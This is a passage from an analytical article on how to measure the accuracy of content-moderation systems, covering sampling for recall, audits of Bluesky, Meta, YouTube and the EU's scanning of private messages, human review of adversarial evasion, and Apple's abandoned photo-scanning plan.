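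An auditor who samples the cleared flags will find that 99% of those decisions were right, mainly because most of the flags were wrong to begin with. Yet the reviewers missed one in ten violations, clearing 90 of the 900 they received. To work out how good the reviewers are, the auditor has to sample both the cleared and the confirmed flags and scale each result up to the size of its group. If 38% of the sampled confirmations are wrong, then reviewers wrongly upheld about 500 flags in all. They correctly cleared about 9,490, which is 95% of the flags that were wrong.

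Small samples can easily miss the problem. An auditor who checks only 300 of the cleared flags has about a 6% chance of finding no violations at all. As a rule of thumb, if a random sample of n items contains no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. For 300 items that is 1%, which on this platform would mean about 96 missed violations. (Seeded test items get round this shortage, but only for the kinds of violation that somebody thought to seed.)

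### Random samples when violations are rare

Precision is cheap to measure. A random sample of 384 flags is enough to estimate it to within five percentage points, whatever the base rate. Recall is much more expensive, because the sample has to contain enough violations, including some that the detector missed. Write b for the base rate, r for the recall and m for the acceptable margin of error. With 95% confidence, the number of posts needed is roughly:

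3.84 × r × (1 − r) ÷ (m² × b)

If recall is about 90% and the auditor wants to know it to within five points, the sample must contain about 138 violations.

| Base rate | Posts to read | Eight-hour shifts at a minute per post |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13,800 | 29 |
| 0.1% | 138,000 | 288 |
| 0.01% | 1.38 million | 2,875 |

This cost is probably one reason why companies publish precision more readily than recall.

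Stratified sampling reduces the number of posts an auditor has to read. The auditor reads a larger share of the posts in groups where violations are likely, then weights the results so that each sampled post counts for the number of posts it represents.

Suppose the 10,000 unflagged posts with the highest scores contain 80 of the example platform's 100 missed violations. The auditor could read 2,000 flagged posts, 6,000 of those 10,000, and 31,000 of the other 979,000 or so unflagged posts. Reading these 39,000 posts would give about the same margin of error as reading 138,000 chosen at random.

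The estimate is still fragile, because each post sampled from the large bottom group stands for about 32 others. One violation found there lowers the estimated recall from 92% to 89%. Grouping by score also helps much less if the detector fails to recognize a type of violation, such as a new coded insult, because those violations will be scattered through the low scores. An auditor who suspects this can also group posts in other ways, such as by language or by whether a user reported them.

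### An audit of Bluesky

Outsiders can rarely draw such samples, because platforms keep their moderation decisions private. The social network Bluesky publishes a log of its decisions. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) used this log to audit the labels that Bluesky's default moderation service put on posts in 2025. Most labels hide a post or put a warning on it rather than remove it.

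The researchers sampled 1,000 labelled posts and another 1,000 chosen at random from the whole network. Two researchers judged whether each post was unsafe under Bluesky's policies, and a third settled disagreements. They agreed with Bluesky on 83.7% of the labelled posts, a precision of 0.837. In the random sample they found 27 unsafe posts, only six of which Bluesky had labelled, so recall was 0.222.

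The labelled sample was stratified, with about 111 posts for each of nine labels, and the overall precision counts every label equally. In practice, the pornography label accounts for about 70% of Bluesky's use of these labels and was right every time in the sample, while "rude" accounts for 2% and was right about half the time. Weighting each label by how often Bluesky used it raises the precision to about 95%, which describes the average labelled post rather than the average kind of label.

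The recall estimate is based on 27 violating posts, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 42%. The sample contained few violations even though its base rate of 2.7% is high for this kind of work. Estimating this recall to within five percentage points would take nearly 10,000 random posts.

The audit also roughly separates labels applied by software from those applied by people. Bluesky's software labels most sexual and graphic content within seconds, while people apply labels such as "rude", "intolerant" and "threat", typically more than a week after the post appears.

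| | Mostly automated labels | Labels with more human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Precision in the labelled sample | 90.3% | 75.5% |
| Unsafe posts in the random sample | 10 | 17 |
| Of these, labelled by Bluesky | 6 | 0 |

Nearly all the posts labelled "rude" were replies, and the researchers judged them without seeing the conversation, which the moderators may have seen. Several times they noted that they needed more context. Their agreement with Bluesky was 90.9% on posts that started a conversation but 71.5% on replies. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that Bluesky's moderators are worse than its software. The people who check a sample should see at least as much as the original reviewer did, or they will count some of their own mistakes as the reviewer's.

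The zero in the last row has a simpler explanation, which is that moderators mostly see posts that somebody has reported.

To find out why the software missed posts, Singh and colleagues searched for unlabelled images that closely resembled labelled ones. They ran 336 of these through a public version of Bluesky's rules, which flagged 47. They judged 36 of the other 289 unsafe. In 22 of the 36, the classifier had given a relevant score that was below the threshold, so lowering the threshold could catch them. In the remaining 14, the classifier had detected something suggestive that Bluesky's rules don't cover, so a lower threshold would not help.

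The researchers describe the 36 posts, 10.7% of the 336, as a lower bound on the loss of recall. That is doubtful, because they picked the images for their resemblance to known violations, so the 10.7% isn't a share of all violations. A targeted search like this is useful for finding faults, but it can't reliably measure how common they are.

### Error rates in the Commission's report

The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) collects figures from five companies that scan private messages in the EU for child sexual abuse material. One of them is Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers.

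| Company | 2023 | 2024 | How the company calculated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Flags that reviewers didn't confirm, as a share of flags |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Flags on which moderators took no action, as a share of flags |
| Meta | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Reversals, as a share of items acted on |
| LinkedIn | 0% (0 of 0) | 0% (0 of 0) | Reversals, as a share of appeals |
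| Microsoft | None given | None given | – |

Yubo's error rate is about a hundred times higher than Meta's, but the two rates measure different stages of moderation. Yubo counts wrong flags that its moderators caught, while Meta counts decisions it withdrew after a user complained.

The same report has enough data to calculate Yubo's figure roughly the way Meta does. In 2023 Yubo suspended 7,720 accounts in the EU and restored about 50 after appeals, or 0.6%. In 2024 it restored none. So Yubo could have reported 0.6% and 0% instead of 20% and 13%, with no change to its detector or its moderators.

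Google's trend also depends on the method. Its share of unconfirmed flags halved between 2023 and 2024, but the number of accounts it reinstated after appeals rose from 10 to 19, while the number it reported fell from 635 to 503. If both counts cover broadly the same accounts, the share reinstated rose from 1.6% to 3.8%.

The companies' tasks also differed: Google's figure covers hash matching against known images, while Yubo's covers new images and grooming, which are much harder for software to judge.

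Google and Yubo use their reviewers' decisions to decide which flags were wrong, so their error rates depend partly on the reviewers, although the Commission writes that the figures reflect only the accuracy of the technology, with human review left out. Careless reviewers make the technology look better. Suppose a detector produces 1,000 flags, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers confirm all the correct ones. If they clear 95 of the wrong flags, the company reports an error rate of 9.5%. If they clear only 20, it reports 2%, and 80 innocent users may have their files reported to the police. If they clear none, it reports an error rate of zero.

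LinkedIn's 0% comes from dividing zero by zero, which is undefined. Microsoft said it had too little data to calculate a rate, though it had reversed its initial decisions on 34 items.

Microsoft identified over 26,000 of the 9.6 billion items it scanned in 2024 as abuse material. That is 0.00027%, or about one in 370,000, a figure that could easily be mistaken for an error rate. If those 26,000 include everything its detector flagged, the false positive rate can't be higher than 0.00027%, and it would be that high only if every flag were wrong. But precision, the share of flags that are correct, could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and the figure doesn't show how much abuse material the scans missed.

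### What the German police count

The German federal police, the BKA, receive reports about German users from NCMEC, the American clearing house to which companies send their tips. In 2024 the BKA received 205,728 reports and found 106,353 (52%) relevant under German criminal law, according to the interior ministry's press release *Sexueller Missbrauch von Kindern* (Bundesministerium des Innern, 2025). In 2023 it had found 89,336 relevant, according to a government answer to parliament (Deutscher Bundestag, 2025).

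The BKA's *Keine Entwarnung* puts the number of relevant reports in 2025 at "over 100,000". Security.NL's *Duitse politie*, a Dutch news report, says most of that year's reports were not relevant. It quotes Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against message scanning, as saying that 113,000 private photos, videos and chats had wrongly reached the German authorities. If that is the number of irrelevant reports, the BKA received between 213,000 and 226,000 reports in total, and between 47% and 50% were relevant.

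Breyer calls the irrelevant reports false alarms, and Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, also calls the irrelevant half of this year's reports false. If irrelevant reports count as false positives, precision is about 50%, which is hard to reconcile with the companies' error rates of 0.12% to 13%, even allowing for how they calculated them.

A report can be irrelevant to the German police even when the detector was right. For example, taz's *Sexuelle Gewalt gegen Kinder* explains that under German law, contacting a child online for sexual purposes is a crime only if the child is under 14. If a detector correctly flags an adult grooming a 15-year-old, the police may have no offence to investigate. This could matter more over time, since NCMEC received about 7,700 grooming reports concerning the EU in 2022 and 106,000 in 2024, according to the Commission's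 report. Other reports may lack the image or messages needed to establish a crime.

Some flags are wrong. Meister (2026) reports in *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* that the BKA accused a web hosting company of distributing child sexual abuse material that turned out to be two legal YouTube videos. The police had evidently not looked at the videos, and they admitted the mistake only after a journalist asked.

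The published totals don't separate these cases. If half of the irrelevant reports in 2024 described something the detector was right to flag, its precision was 76% instead of 52%. The BKA could find out with fairly little work by sorting a random sample of about 400 irrelevant reports by the reason for rejecting them, which would estimate each reason's share to within five percentage points. Breyer's complaint about privacy would still apply if the result were favourable, because the police would still receive lawful chats that the detector had correctly flagged.

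A report marked "relevant" can still be wrong. BKA staff screen the reports for leads, and an investigation may later clear the suspect. In September 2026, *Effiziente Strafverfolgung im digitalen Raum* (Rupp, Jünger et al., 2026), a parliamentary question from the far-right AfD party, asked how many of the 106,353 reports had led to investigations, searches, charges or convictions. Those numbers would show what the reports achieved, but a low conviction rate could also be due to weak evidence or a shortage of investigators.

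### Reversals as a minimum

Meta's 0.12% is easier to interpret as a minimum than as an error rate. When a platform restores a post after an appeal, it concedes that the removal was wrong. But the number of reversals leaves out wrongful removals that users never appealed and those where the platform rejected the appeal. It is therefore a lower bound on the number of wrongful removals, as Agarwal and colleagues argue in their theoretical paper.

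Reversals on appeal give a minimum for the number of mistakes, because any mistakes affecting people who didn't appeal would only add to it. They are a poor way to estimate the total because people who appeal aren't typical, which is the usual objection to appeals data.

In the paper's illustration, a platform removes one million posts and promises that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong. It later reverses 47,000 of them. This establishes, without any sampling, that at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong and that the platform broke its promise.

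Some reversals may not be admissions of error. A platform might restore a post as a goodwill gesture or because the user supplied new information. The conclusion still holds if more than 30,000 of the 47,000 reversals were genuine, so up to 36.2% could have had other reasons. The platform also doesn't have to wait for all the appeals. If every reversal is genuine, it has missed its target once reversals pass 30,000, about 64% of the eventual total.

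The argument depends on several assumptions:

- Every reversal belongs to one of the million removals, and the platform counts none of them twice.
- The second reviewer applied the same rules to the same evidence, and was no more lenient than the standard behind the target.
- The second reviewer was competent, apart from a limited share of reversals that weren't genuine.
- The platform set the 3% target before it knew the results, and meant it to apply to this particular set of removals.

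A company can easily violate the first assumption by dividing this year's reversals by this year's removals, because some of those reversals will concern posts it removed last year. In the Commission's table, Meta's reversals fell from 11,600 to 1,800 while its removals more than halved, so reversals of the previous year's removals could noticeably affect its rate. The Commission doesn't explain how Meta matched reversals to removals.

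A low number of reversals is weak evidence that few removals were wrong. If the platform in the illustration had reversed only 10,000 removals, the true error rate could still have been 1% or 10%. A platform can also lower the number by making appeals difficult or rejecting more of them. Agarwal and colleagues therefore want platforms to report what share of removals users could appeal. The number also stays low when a second reviewer misreads a rule in the same way as the first and upholds the mistake.

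User reports provide a minimum count of the violations a detector missed. Suppose a detector correctly flags 900 posts, and reports later lead the platform to remove another 150 that the detector had not flagged, under the same rules. The detector missed at least 150 violations, so its recall is at most 86%.

The paper reports no empirical test and uses invented figures, although its authors work for Meta, which has the records needed to try the method. The logic is simple enough to be convincing without a test, but it is unclear how often real platforms would have enough reversals to contradict their own targets. The method also seems likely to work better for careless platforms than for good ones. If a platform has a 3% target and users appeal only 5% of removals, as they did with Meta's in the Commission's 2024 figures, more than half of appeals would have to succeed before the check could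 show that the platform had missed its target.

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The DSA requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible rate of error of their automated moderation. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the DSA doesn't define "accuracy" or require a target set in advance.

Without a target, there is nothing to compare the number of reversals against. The missing definition is a bigger problem, because a platform can define its error rate as the share of removals that it reversed. The platform in the illustration would then report 95.3% accuracy, and its reversals could never be used to check that figure because it is calculated from them. The platform would report 100% accuracy if it rejected every appeal.

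Agarwal and colleagues cite one group that interprets the DSA's "accuracy" more strictly, as precision and recall, both estimated from random samples. These measures would be far more informative, although, as the sample sizes above show, estimating recall for rare violations would require large samples. An easier improvement would be for platforms to publish the number of decisions, the number that users could appeal and the number reversed, all for the same set of decisions, alongside a target announced beforehand.

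### YouTube in 2020

In March 2020, when the pandemic kept many reviewers out of the office, YouTube let its software remove more videos without human review. Its published figures from before and after the change show roughly what happened.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
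| Successful appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Removals reversed | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Users appealed just under 3% of removals in both periods, but their appeals succeeded twice as often in the second. The minimum number of wrongful removals roughly quadrupled. The most natural explanation is that reviewers had been catching many of the software's mistakes. YouTube went back to relying more on reviewers later in the year.

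But other things changed besides the reviewers' absence. YouTube had deliberately accepted more wrongful removals so that fewer harmful videos would stay up, and people may have uploaded different videos during the lockdowns. We also can't tell from the figures how many of the extra 5.3 million removals were correct. Half of the appeals succeeded, but people whose videos broke the rules had less reason to appeal, so the share of all removals that were wrong was probably much lower.

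A fairer comparison would use the same pool of flags with and without review. A company could send a random half of its flags to reviewers, act automatically on the rest, and have specialists judge a sample from each half. This would remove some harmless posts for the sake of the experiment. To avoid that, the company can record what the software would have done with each flag and then let a reviewer decide as usual. Where the software and the reviewer agree, the review changed nothing, so specialists only need to judge a sample of the cases where they differ.

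## What machine-only tests of evasion and attack leave out

Audits and appeals show how a review system handles what people ordinarily post. Some people also try to defeat the detector, either by changing an item or their own appearance to avoid a flag (evasion) or by making a harmless item trigger one (an induced false flag). Researchers mostly study these attacks with machine-only evaluations, which score the detector's output without involving a human reviewer.

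### What an attack success rate counts

These tests usually report an attack success rate, the share of altered items that the detector gets wrong. Suppose a detector flags 800 of 1,000 violating posts. Researchers alter those 800, and the detector misses 720 of them, a success rate of 90%. If the researchers also counted the 200 posts that the detector had already missed, they would report 92%. Papers on defences often report the share of altered items that the detector still gets right. According to *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), most researchers call a model robust if that share reaches a certain percentage.

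Some people who break a real platform's rules don't try to fool the detector, so neither figure is the share of violations that would get through there. The share of attackers also affects whether a defence is worth using. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a defence for an image classifier that reduced mistakes on altered pictures but caused more on ordinary ones. It was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

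An attack success rate also leaves out what happens after the detector's mistake. A reviewer might still see the item, or the changes that fooled the detector might spoil it for its intended audience. The attack might take more resources than it is worth. The defender might notice the attack and update the detector, after which the attack may fail. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticises earlier reviews of such attacks for ignoring that modern detectors change over time.

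These omissions mostly make attacks look more dangerous than they are. But the tests can also understate the danger, because researchers measure only the attacks they think of. Gilmer and colleagues cite later work that found 18 proposed defences weaker than first reported. They also tested the best available defence for software that reads handwritten digits, which had withstood many attacks that used small changes. When they allowed larger changes that left the digit easy to read, it failed every time. With another simple kind of visible change, they typically needed only six attempts to cause a mistake.

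### What a reviewer can do about an attack

If the detector doesn't flag an altered item, people who review flags never see it. But an attack can count as a success in a test and still send the item to a reviewer. For example, on a platform with three score bands, altering a post may only move it from the automatic removal band to the middle band, which people review.

One security company's detector for phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords and other data) has such a middle band. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) explains that the detector treats clear imitations of well-known brands as phishing and queues uncertain cases for human operators. In July 2022 the detector classed roughly 9,000 phishing pages as uncertain, according to *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023). Draganovic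 and colleagues call these pages "evasions", while *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) calls them "false negatives". Both names are fair in that users could open the pages before operators reviewed them. But the pages went to people who could recognise them as phishing, so the harm depended partly on how quickly the operators worked.

Reviewers can do more about induced false flags, since a harmless picture usually still looks harmless to a person, but checking each one takes time. Suppose an attacker adds 10,000 induced false flags to the example platform's usual 10,890 flags. At a minute each, reviewers need another 167 hours to clear them. If the platform has no spare staff and reviewers pick flags at random, they will reach only about half of the real violations among the flags and confirm about 420 instead of 810. An attacker could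 therefore use harmless items to protect violations that the detector has correctly flagged. Flag precision also falls from 8.3% to 4.3%, which may lead reviewers to miss more of the violations they do see.

The platform can limit the damage by grouping near-identical flags so that a reviewer can clear them together, and by restricting accounts that keep producing them. Neither measure helps if the software removes high-scoring items automatically. The owner of a harmless item then has to appeal.

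After getting past the detector, many items also have to work on a person. A phishing page has to deceive its victim, and changes that fool the software may make the page look suspicious. Looking suspicious protects people only if the audience isn't on the attacker's side. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of an illegal stream of a boxing match, whose viewers will accept obvious changes as long as they can enjoy the fight. People who trade abuse images are presumably just as tolerant. When somebody posts an intimate image to humiliate the person in it, the attack works as long as viewers can recognise that person.

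### How readers judged altered text

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested whether altered text still has its intended effect on readers. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, they showed 378 adults short reviews of films and businesses. Nine published attacks had replaced words in some of the reviews, causing a language model to misjudge whether they were positive or negative. In the main part of the study, each participant read five altered and five original reviews without knowing which were which.

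| | Altered reviews | Original reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Readers correctly judged positive or negative | 71.9% | 88.8% |
| Readers thought a computer had altered the text | 60.3% | 21.4% |
| Average clarity, from 1 to 4 | 2.60 | 3.44 |

Readers judged only 55.4% of the reviews correctly under two of the attacks, little better than guessing, but under four others they did about as well as on the original reviews. Changing more words made readers more suspicious but no more likely to misread the review.

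The results from Dyrmishi and colleagues show that success rates measured only on a model are too high for attacks that depend on a reader. Their conclusion that existing text attacks are impractical where people are involved is too broad, partly because readers misjudged 11% of the original reviews as well as 28% of the altered ones. The attacks therefore account for about 17 percentage points of that 28%.

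Readers' suspicion is also less useful when few posts are altered. Half the texts in the test were altered, and the participants knew that some were. If only 1% of the posts in a review queue were altered, and reviewers suspected altered and unaltered posts at the same rates as the participants did, about one in 36 of the posts they suspected would be altered. Texts that readers suspect can still do harm. A threat in odd wording may frighten its target just as much, and a reader can understand an insult without believing that a person wrote it.

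The attacks date from 2018 to 2021. Language models have since become much more fluent, so texts altered with their help would probably give readers fewer clues.

(The paper also reports that readers were less suspicious of texts with grammar mistakes and noticed fewer mistakes in heavily altered texts. Someone may have reversed the answers. The questionnaire asked whether a text *respected* the rules of grammar, and both findings make more sense if "yes" meant that it did.)

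### Phishing pages that fooled software and people

Phishing is a better test of real harm because the attacker has to deceive both the software and the victim. Yuan and colleagues recruited 470 Americans and showed each 15 screenshots, about half of them phishing pages. The phishing pages were ordinary ones for one group, while those shown to the other group had evaded either a detector the researchers had built or a commercial one.

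| Phishing pages | Share recognised as phishing |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% |
| Evaded the researchers' detector, with spelling mistakes | 85% |
| Evaded the researchers' detector, with one of three visual changes | 50–56% |
| Evaded the commercial detector | 63% |

The spelling mistakes revealed the page as phishing, but the visual changes did almost nothing to expose it. Few participants mentioned the visual changes when explaining their answers, even among those who correctly called the page phishing. So the loss of quality that Dyrmishi and colleagues found in text doesn't occur with every kind of item.

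Participants recognised more of the pages that had evaded the commercial detector than of the ordinary ones. The evasion may not be the reason, since those pages could have been badly made. The lab-made pages that most often fooled people had evaded only the researchers' own detector, so the study doesn't show whether they would have evaded a commercial one.

Everyone in this study knew it was about phishing, which probably made them more alert than usual. Draganovic and colleagues didn't tell their 126 participants that phishing was the subject. Some of the pages that had got past the commercial detector's stricter threshold deceived most people, including IT experts, but most people easily recognised others as phishing.

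### What attackers would choose to do

Most research on defences has assumed an attacker who has little reason to exist, according to Gilmer and colleagues. They found the same rules in well over fifty papers. The attacker receives a randomly chosen item and may change it only slightly, usually on the theory that people mustn't notice. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system in which an attacker would have to obey these rules and couldn't find a convincing one. They propose sorting attacks by what a person must still perceive:

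- The item must look identical to the original. This is the assumption for which they found no good example.
- The content must survive, as in the boxing match.
- The item must not arouse suspicion, as when a banned person in disguise walks past guards.
- The item must contain something in particular, such as the advertisement in a spam email.
- Anything will do, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone in private.

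Adding a human check can change which attack makes sense. Suppose software scans camera footage for people banned from a site, and the guards don't know the banned faces but check that nobody's face is covered. An intruder needs a disguise that fools the software and looks like an ordinary face. If a guard compares each visitor with the photograph the software has matched, the disguise also has to pass that comparison. Similarly, a motorist who causes software to misread a number plate may only ensure that a person looks at the photograph, so a method that fools both the software and the person would work better.

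An attacker may also have an easier option that involves no machine learning. Researchers often use the example of subtly altering a stop sign to confuse a self-driving car, but a vandal could knock the sign over, and the cars need to cope with missing signs anyway.

Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a paper on security should start from a real system and a plausible attacker. They also argue that researchers should assume a defence makes a system less secure if it makes more mistakes on ordinary items, because an attacker can submit unaltered items until one gets through. One of them, Ian Goodfellow, partly disagrees, arguing that the number of mistakes matters less for security than whether attackers can easily find and repeat them. His objection is a good one for review queues, because a detector with few weaknesses can still let through thousands of posts if one weakness becomes widely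 known.

### Evidence from real attacks

Many academic attacks compute gradients, which means they use a model's internal calculations to work out which changes will mislead it most. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found no real case of this. They then examined the 9,000 uncertain phishing pages. The vast majority simply differed from anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the rest, the phishers had used techniques known for decades.

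Real detectors are also harder to study from outside than the models in most papers. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's four-layer spam detection system. The upper layers stop most attacks, often without machine learning, and only a few cases reach the most sophisticated models. The results aren't immediate, so spammers may get no useful feedback and may not know that a model classified them.

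Attackers also have to consider the time and money an attack takes. Researchers usually measure this by the number of attempts needed, which can be misleading. In a 2021 competition, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector in as few attempts as possible. The winners needed 320 attempts but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their own expertise rather than on attack algorithms. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none included the attackers' labour.

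Other work broadly agrees. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases that others had presented as real-world attacks. It separates those that academics carried out without malice, those in which a real attacker wouldn't have achieved anything, and those that ordinary security measures could largely prevent. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intrusions, still reports no concrete evidence that a real intruder has used gradients, but it relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues for this, not on new field evidence.

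This evidence leaves out attacks that escaped notice, as Apruzzese and colleagues partly acknowledge when they say they can't prove what attackers do. An incident database contains only attacks that somebody discovered. The phishing sample included only pages that the detector scored as uncertain, so it excluded any attack good enough to get a low score.

The finding is also less comforting for the public than for researchers who worry about sophisticated attacks, because phishers don't need new tricks if old ones still work. Sophisticated attacks may be getting cheaper too. The head of AI at Sophos, a security company, argued that the expensive part is building a tool that can produce varied attacks, and AI models can now do much more of that kind of programming than they could in 2022.

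### Image changes that also affect people

People are not completely resistant to changes that fool machines. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested people with pictures slightly altered to push a model towards a wrong answer, such as "cat". When asked which of two pictures looked more like a cat, although neither showed one, people chose the picture altered towards "cat" more often than would be expected by chance.

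Earlier studies had disagreed on a related question, whether people can predict how a machine will label adversarial images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that they often can. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found only weak agreement between people and machines, which fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for the choice of images and possible answers. Veerabadran and colleagues measured a shift in people's own judgement, so their result doesn't depend on whether people can predict a machine's label.

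The shift in reviewers' judgment is much smaller than the mistakes models make. A reviewer will still see an elephant in an altered picture that a model may confidently call a clock. The effect matters more if the reviewer was already unsure, for instance about whether two similar faces belong to the same person. Hurried reviewers may be more vulnerable, since Gilmer and colleagues cite research in which such changes fooled people who had very little time to look. It would therefore be unwise to assume that a reviewer's mistakes are independent of an attack on the detector.

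### Apple's plan to scan photos

Apple designed a system in which human review was one of several protections against induced false flags. In August 2021 it announced that it would look for known child sexual abuse images among photos that American users uploaded to its iCloud storage service. Software on the phone would compare a fingerprint of each photo with fingerprints from NCMEC and other child protection organisations. Apple wouldn't be able to see the matching photos until an account had about 30 matches. A reviewer would then look at low-resolution copies. If the reviewer confirmed that they showed abuse, Apple would disable the account and report it to NCMEC.

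Apple claimed that the chance of wrongly flagging a given account was less than one in a trillion per year. It had found three false matches in a test of 100 million photos but assumed a much higher rate of one in a million for its calculation. At that rate, a person with a million photos would have about one false match, and reaching 30 would be almost impossible.

But that calculation assumes that false matches happen independently and by accident. Ten nearly identical photos of the same scene might all match for the same reason. More importantly, an attacker who can make false matches on purpose only needs to get about 30 suitable pictures into somebody's library. The threshold makes this more work, but the one-in-a-trillion odds no longer apply.

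Within two weeks of the announcement, outside researchers had found a version of the matching software on existing iPhones and produced two different pictures with the same fingerprint. Apple replied that the software they found wasn't the final version, and that a second, secret fingerprint check on its servers would reject such false matches before a reviewer saw them.

The researchers' demonstration tested only the software. To get an innocent person reported, an attacker would also have had to match fingerprints in a database that the public couldn't see, pass the secret check and convince the reviewer. No reviewer would mistake a picture of a dog for child abuse. Critics raised the harder case of legal pornography altered to match the database, since a low-resolution copy might not show whether a young-looking person was an adult. The reviewer would also have known that the software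 had matched about 30 photos, which might have made the flag harder to doubt.

The threshold also had a downside for the public, because an account with 20 known abuse images would never have reached a reviewer. Anyone could have avoided the scan by not using iCloud for photos, which takes no technical skill.

Many of Apple's critics worried more about what else the system might search for than about false matches. More than 90 civil society groups urged the company to abandon the plan, warning that governments could demand that it search for other material, such as political images. Apple said that it would refuse, that it would use only fingerprints supplied by organisations in at least two countries, and that its reviewers would notice if the matching photos didn't show abuse. These safeguards would help against a bad database entry or a corrupt supplier. They would help less against a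 government with power over Apple, which could also order the company to report what the reviewers found.

Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and confirmed in December 2022 that it had dropped it. In 2023 it explained that scanning privately stored photos would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to wider surveillance. Since the system never ran, nobody knows how well its reviewers would have recognised an induced false flag.

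### Privacy tools against face recognition

Some people use evasion to protect themselves. Several tools alter the photos that users post online, so that face recognition software trained on those photos fails to identify those users in later, unaltered pictures. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) reports that its method cut a model's accuracy on protected people to 8%. This is also a measure of attack success, but here a successful attack benefits the person in the photo. It has the same limits as other such measures, since it describes particular models in a particular test.

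Later facial recognition software can undo the protection that altering a photo provides. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, point out that users alter a photo once, before they post it, and it then has to fool every future model. Unlike a phisher, who can replace a page that stops working, they can't change copies already in a company's database. The company can keep the photos and wait for better software, without needing to know about the tool. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested two such tools, LowKey and Fawkes, which people had downloaded more than 500,000 times, and concluded that they give a false sense of security.

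That criticism applies most to people who need to stay unidentifiable for years, such as a protester who fears a future government. A tool that works for a year might still be worthwhile for someone hiding from a stalker who uses today's face search services. But it won't help if friends have posted enough unaltered photos of the victim.

These tools also aren't meant to stop people from recognising a face, because users want their friends to know who is in the picture. *FoggySight* (2020) describes a tool aimed at face search services and recommends other approaches for people who also need to hide from human viewers. An investigator who already suspects someone can find that person's photos by name and compare the faces directly.

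Altering one's online photos is unlikely to help against live facial recognition by the police, because their watchlists consist largely of photographs from police records, which the people pictured can't alter.

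## Estimating real-world protection from test results

An estimate of how much harm gets past the whole system depends on the attack success rate, what reviewers do with the items that are still flagged, what other people notice, and whether an altered item can still do harm. Some of these inputs will be guesses, so each needs a range as well as a best estimate.

### The chance of getting through

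If flag review is the only protection, a platform stops a violating post only when the detector flags it and a reviewer confirms the flag. Write r for the detector's recall on altered posts and v for the reviewer's recall on the ones it flags. The chance that an altered post gets through is:

1 − r × v

Independent channels such as user reports then remove a share u of what is left, and only a share k of altered posts still means the same thing to readers. The share that gets through and does harm is therefore:

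(1 − r × v) × (1 − u) × k

Suppose 80% of altered posts go unflagged in a test, so r is 20%. Reviewers confirm 90% of the flagged posts, which removes 18 of every 100 altered posts and leaves 82 up. If 40% of altered posts keep their meaning and nobody reports any, about 33 of every 100 stay up and still do harm.

On the example platform, 19% of unaltered violations get through. Altering posts raises the detector's miss rate from 10% to 80%, but it raises the share that does harm only from 19% to 33%. If fewer than about 23% of altered posts kept their meaning, altered posts would do harm less often than unaltered ones.

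### Which input matters most

The next table varies one input at a time and holds the others at their best estimates. The ranges are invented.

| Input | Best estimate | Range | Share that gets through and does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered posts that the detector misses | 80% | 60–95% | 26–38% |
| Flagged posts that reviewers confirm | 90% | 60–95% | 32–35% |
| Remaining posts removed after user reports | 0% | 0–30% | 23–33% |
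| Altered posts that keep their meaning | 40% | 20–80% | 16–66% |

The share of altered posts that keep their meaning affects the estimate most, partly because it has the widest range. Showing 200 altered posts to readers would measure that share to within about seven percentage points and narrow the final estimate to between 27% and 38%. That would be a better use of money than another test of the detector.

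Reviewer recall hardly matters for altered posts because reviewers see only 20 of every 100. It matters much more for ordinary violations, where the share getting through would rise from 19% to 46% if reviewers confirmed 60% of flagged violations instead of 90%.

The estimate ranges from 9%, with all four inputs at their most favourable values, to 78%, with all four at their least favourable. The true figure is unlikely to be at either end, but an organisation that has measured none of the inputs can't rule out much in between.

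The formula also assumes that posts which evade the detector are as likely to keep their meaning as posts which don't. Heavier changes may evade the detector more often but also confuse readers more. If only 30% of the unflagged posts kept their meaning, compared with 80% of the flagged ones, the overall figure would still be 40%, but the share doing harm would fall from 33% to 26%. Readers should therefore judge whether the posts that the detector missed kept their meaning. Reviewer recall should likewise be measured on altered posts, since an alteration may mislead reviewers too.

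If only 5% of the platform's violating posts are altered, about 20% of all violations get through and do harm, and nearly all of those are unaltered. User reports also take time, so a post may do much of its harm before it comes down.

### Repeated attempts

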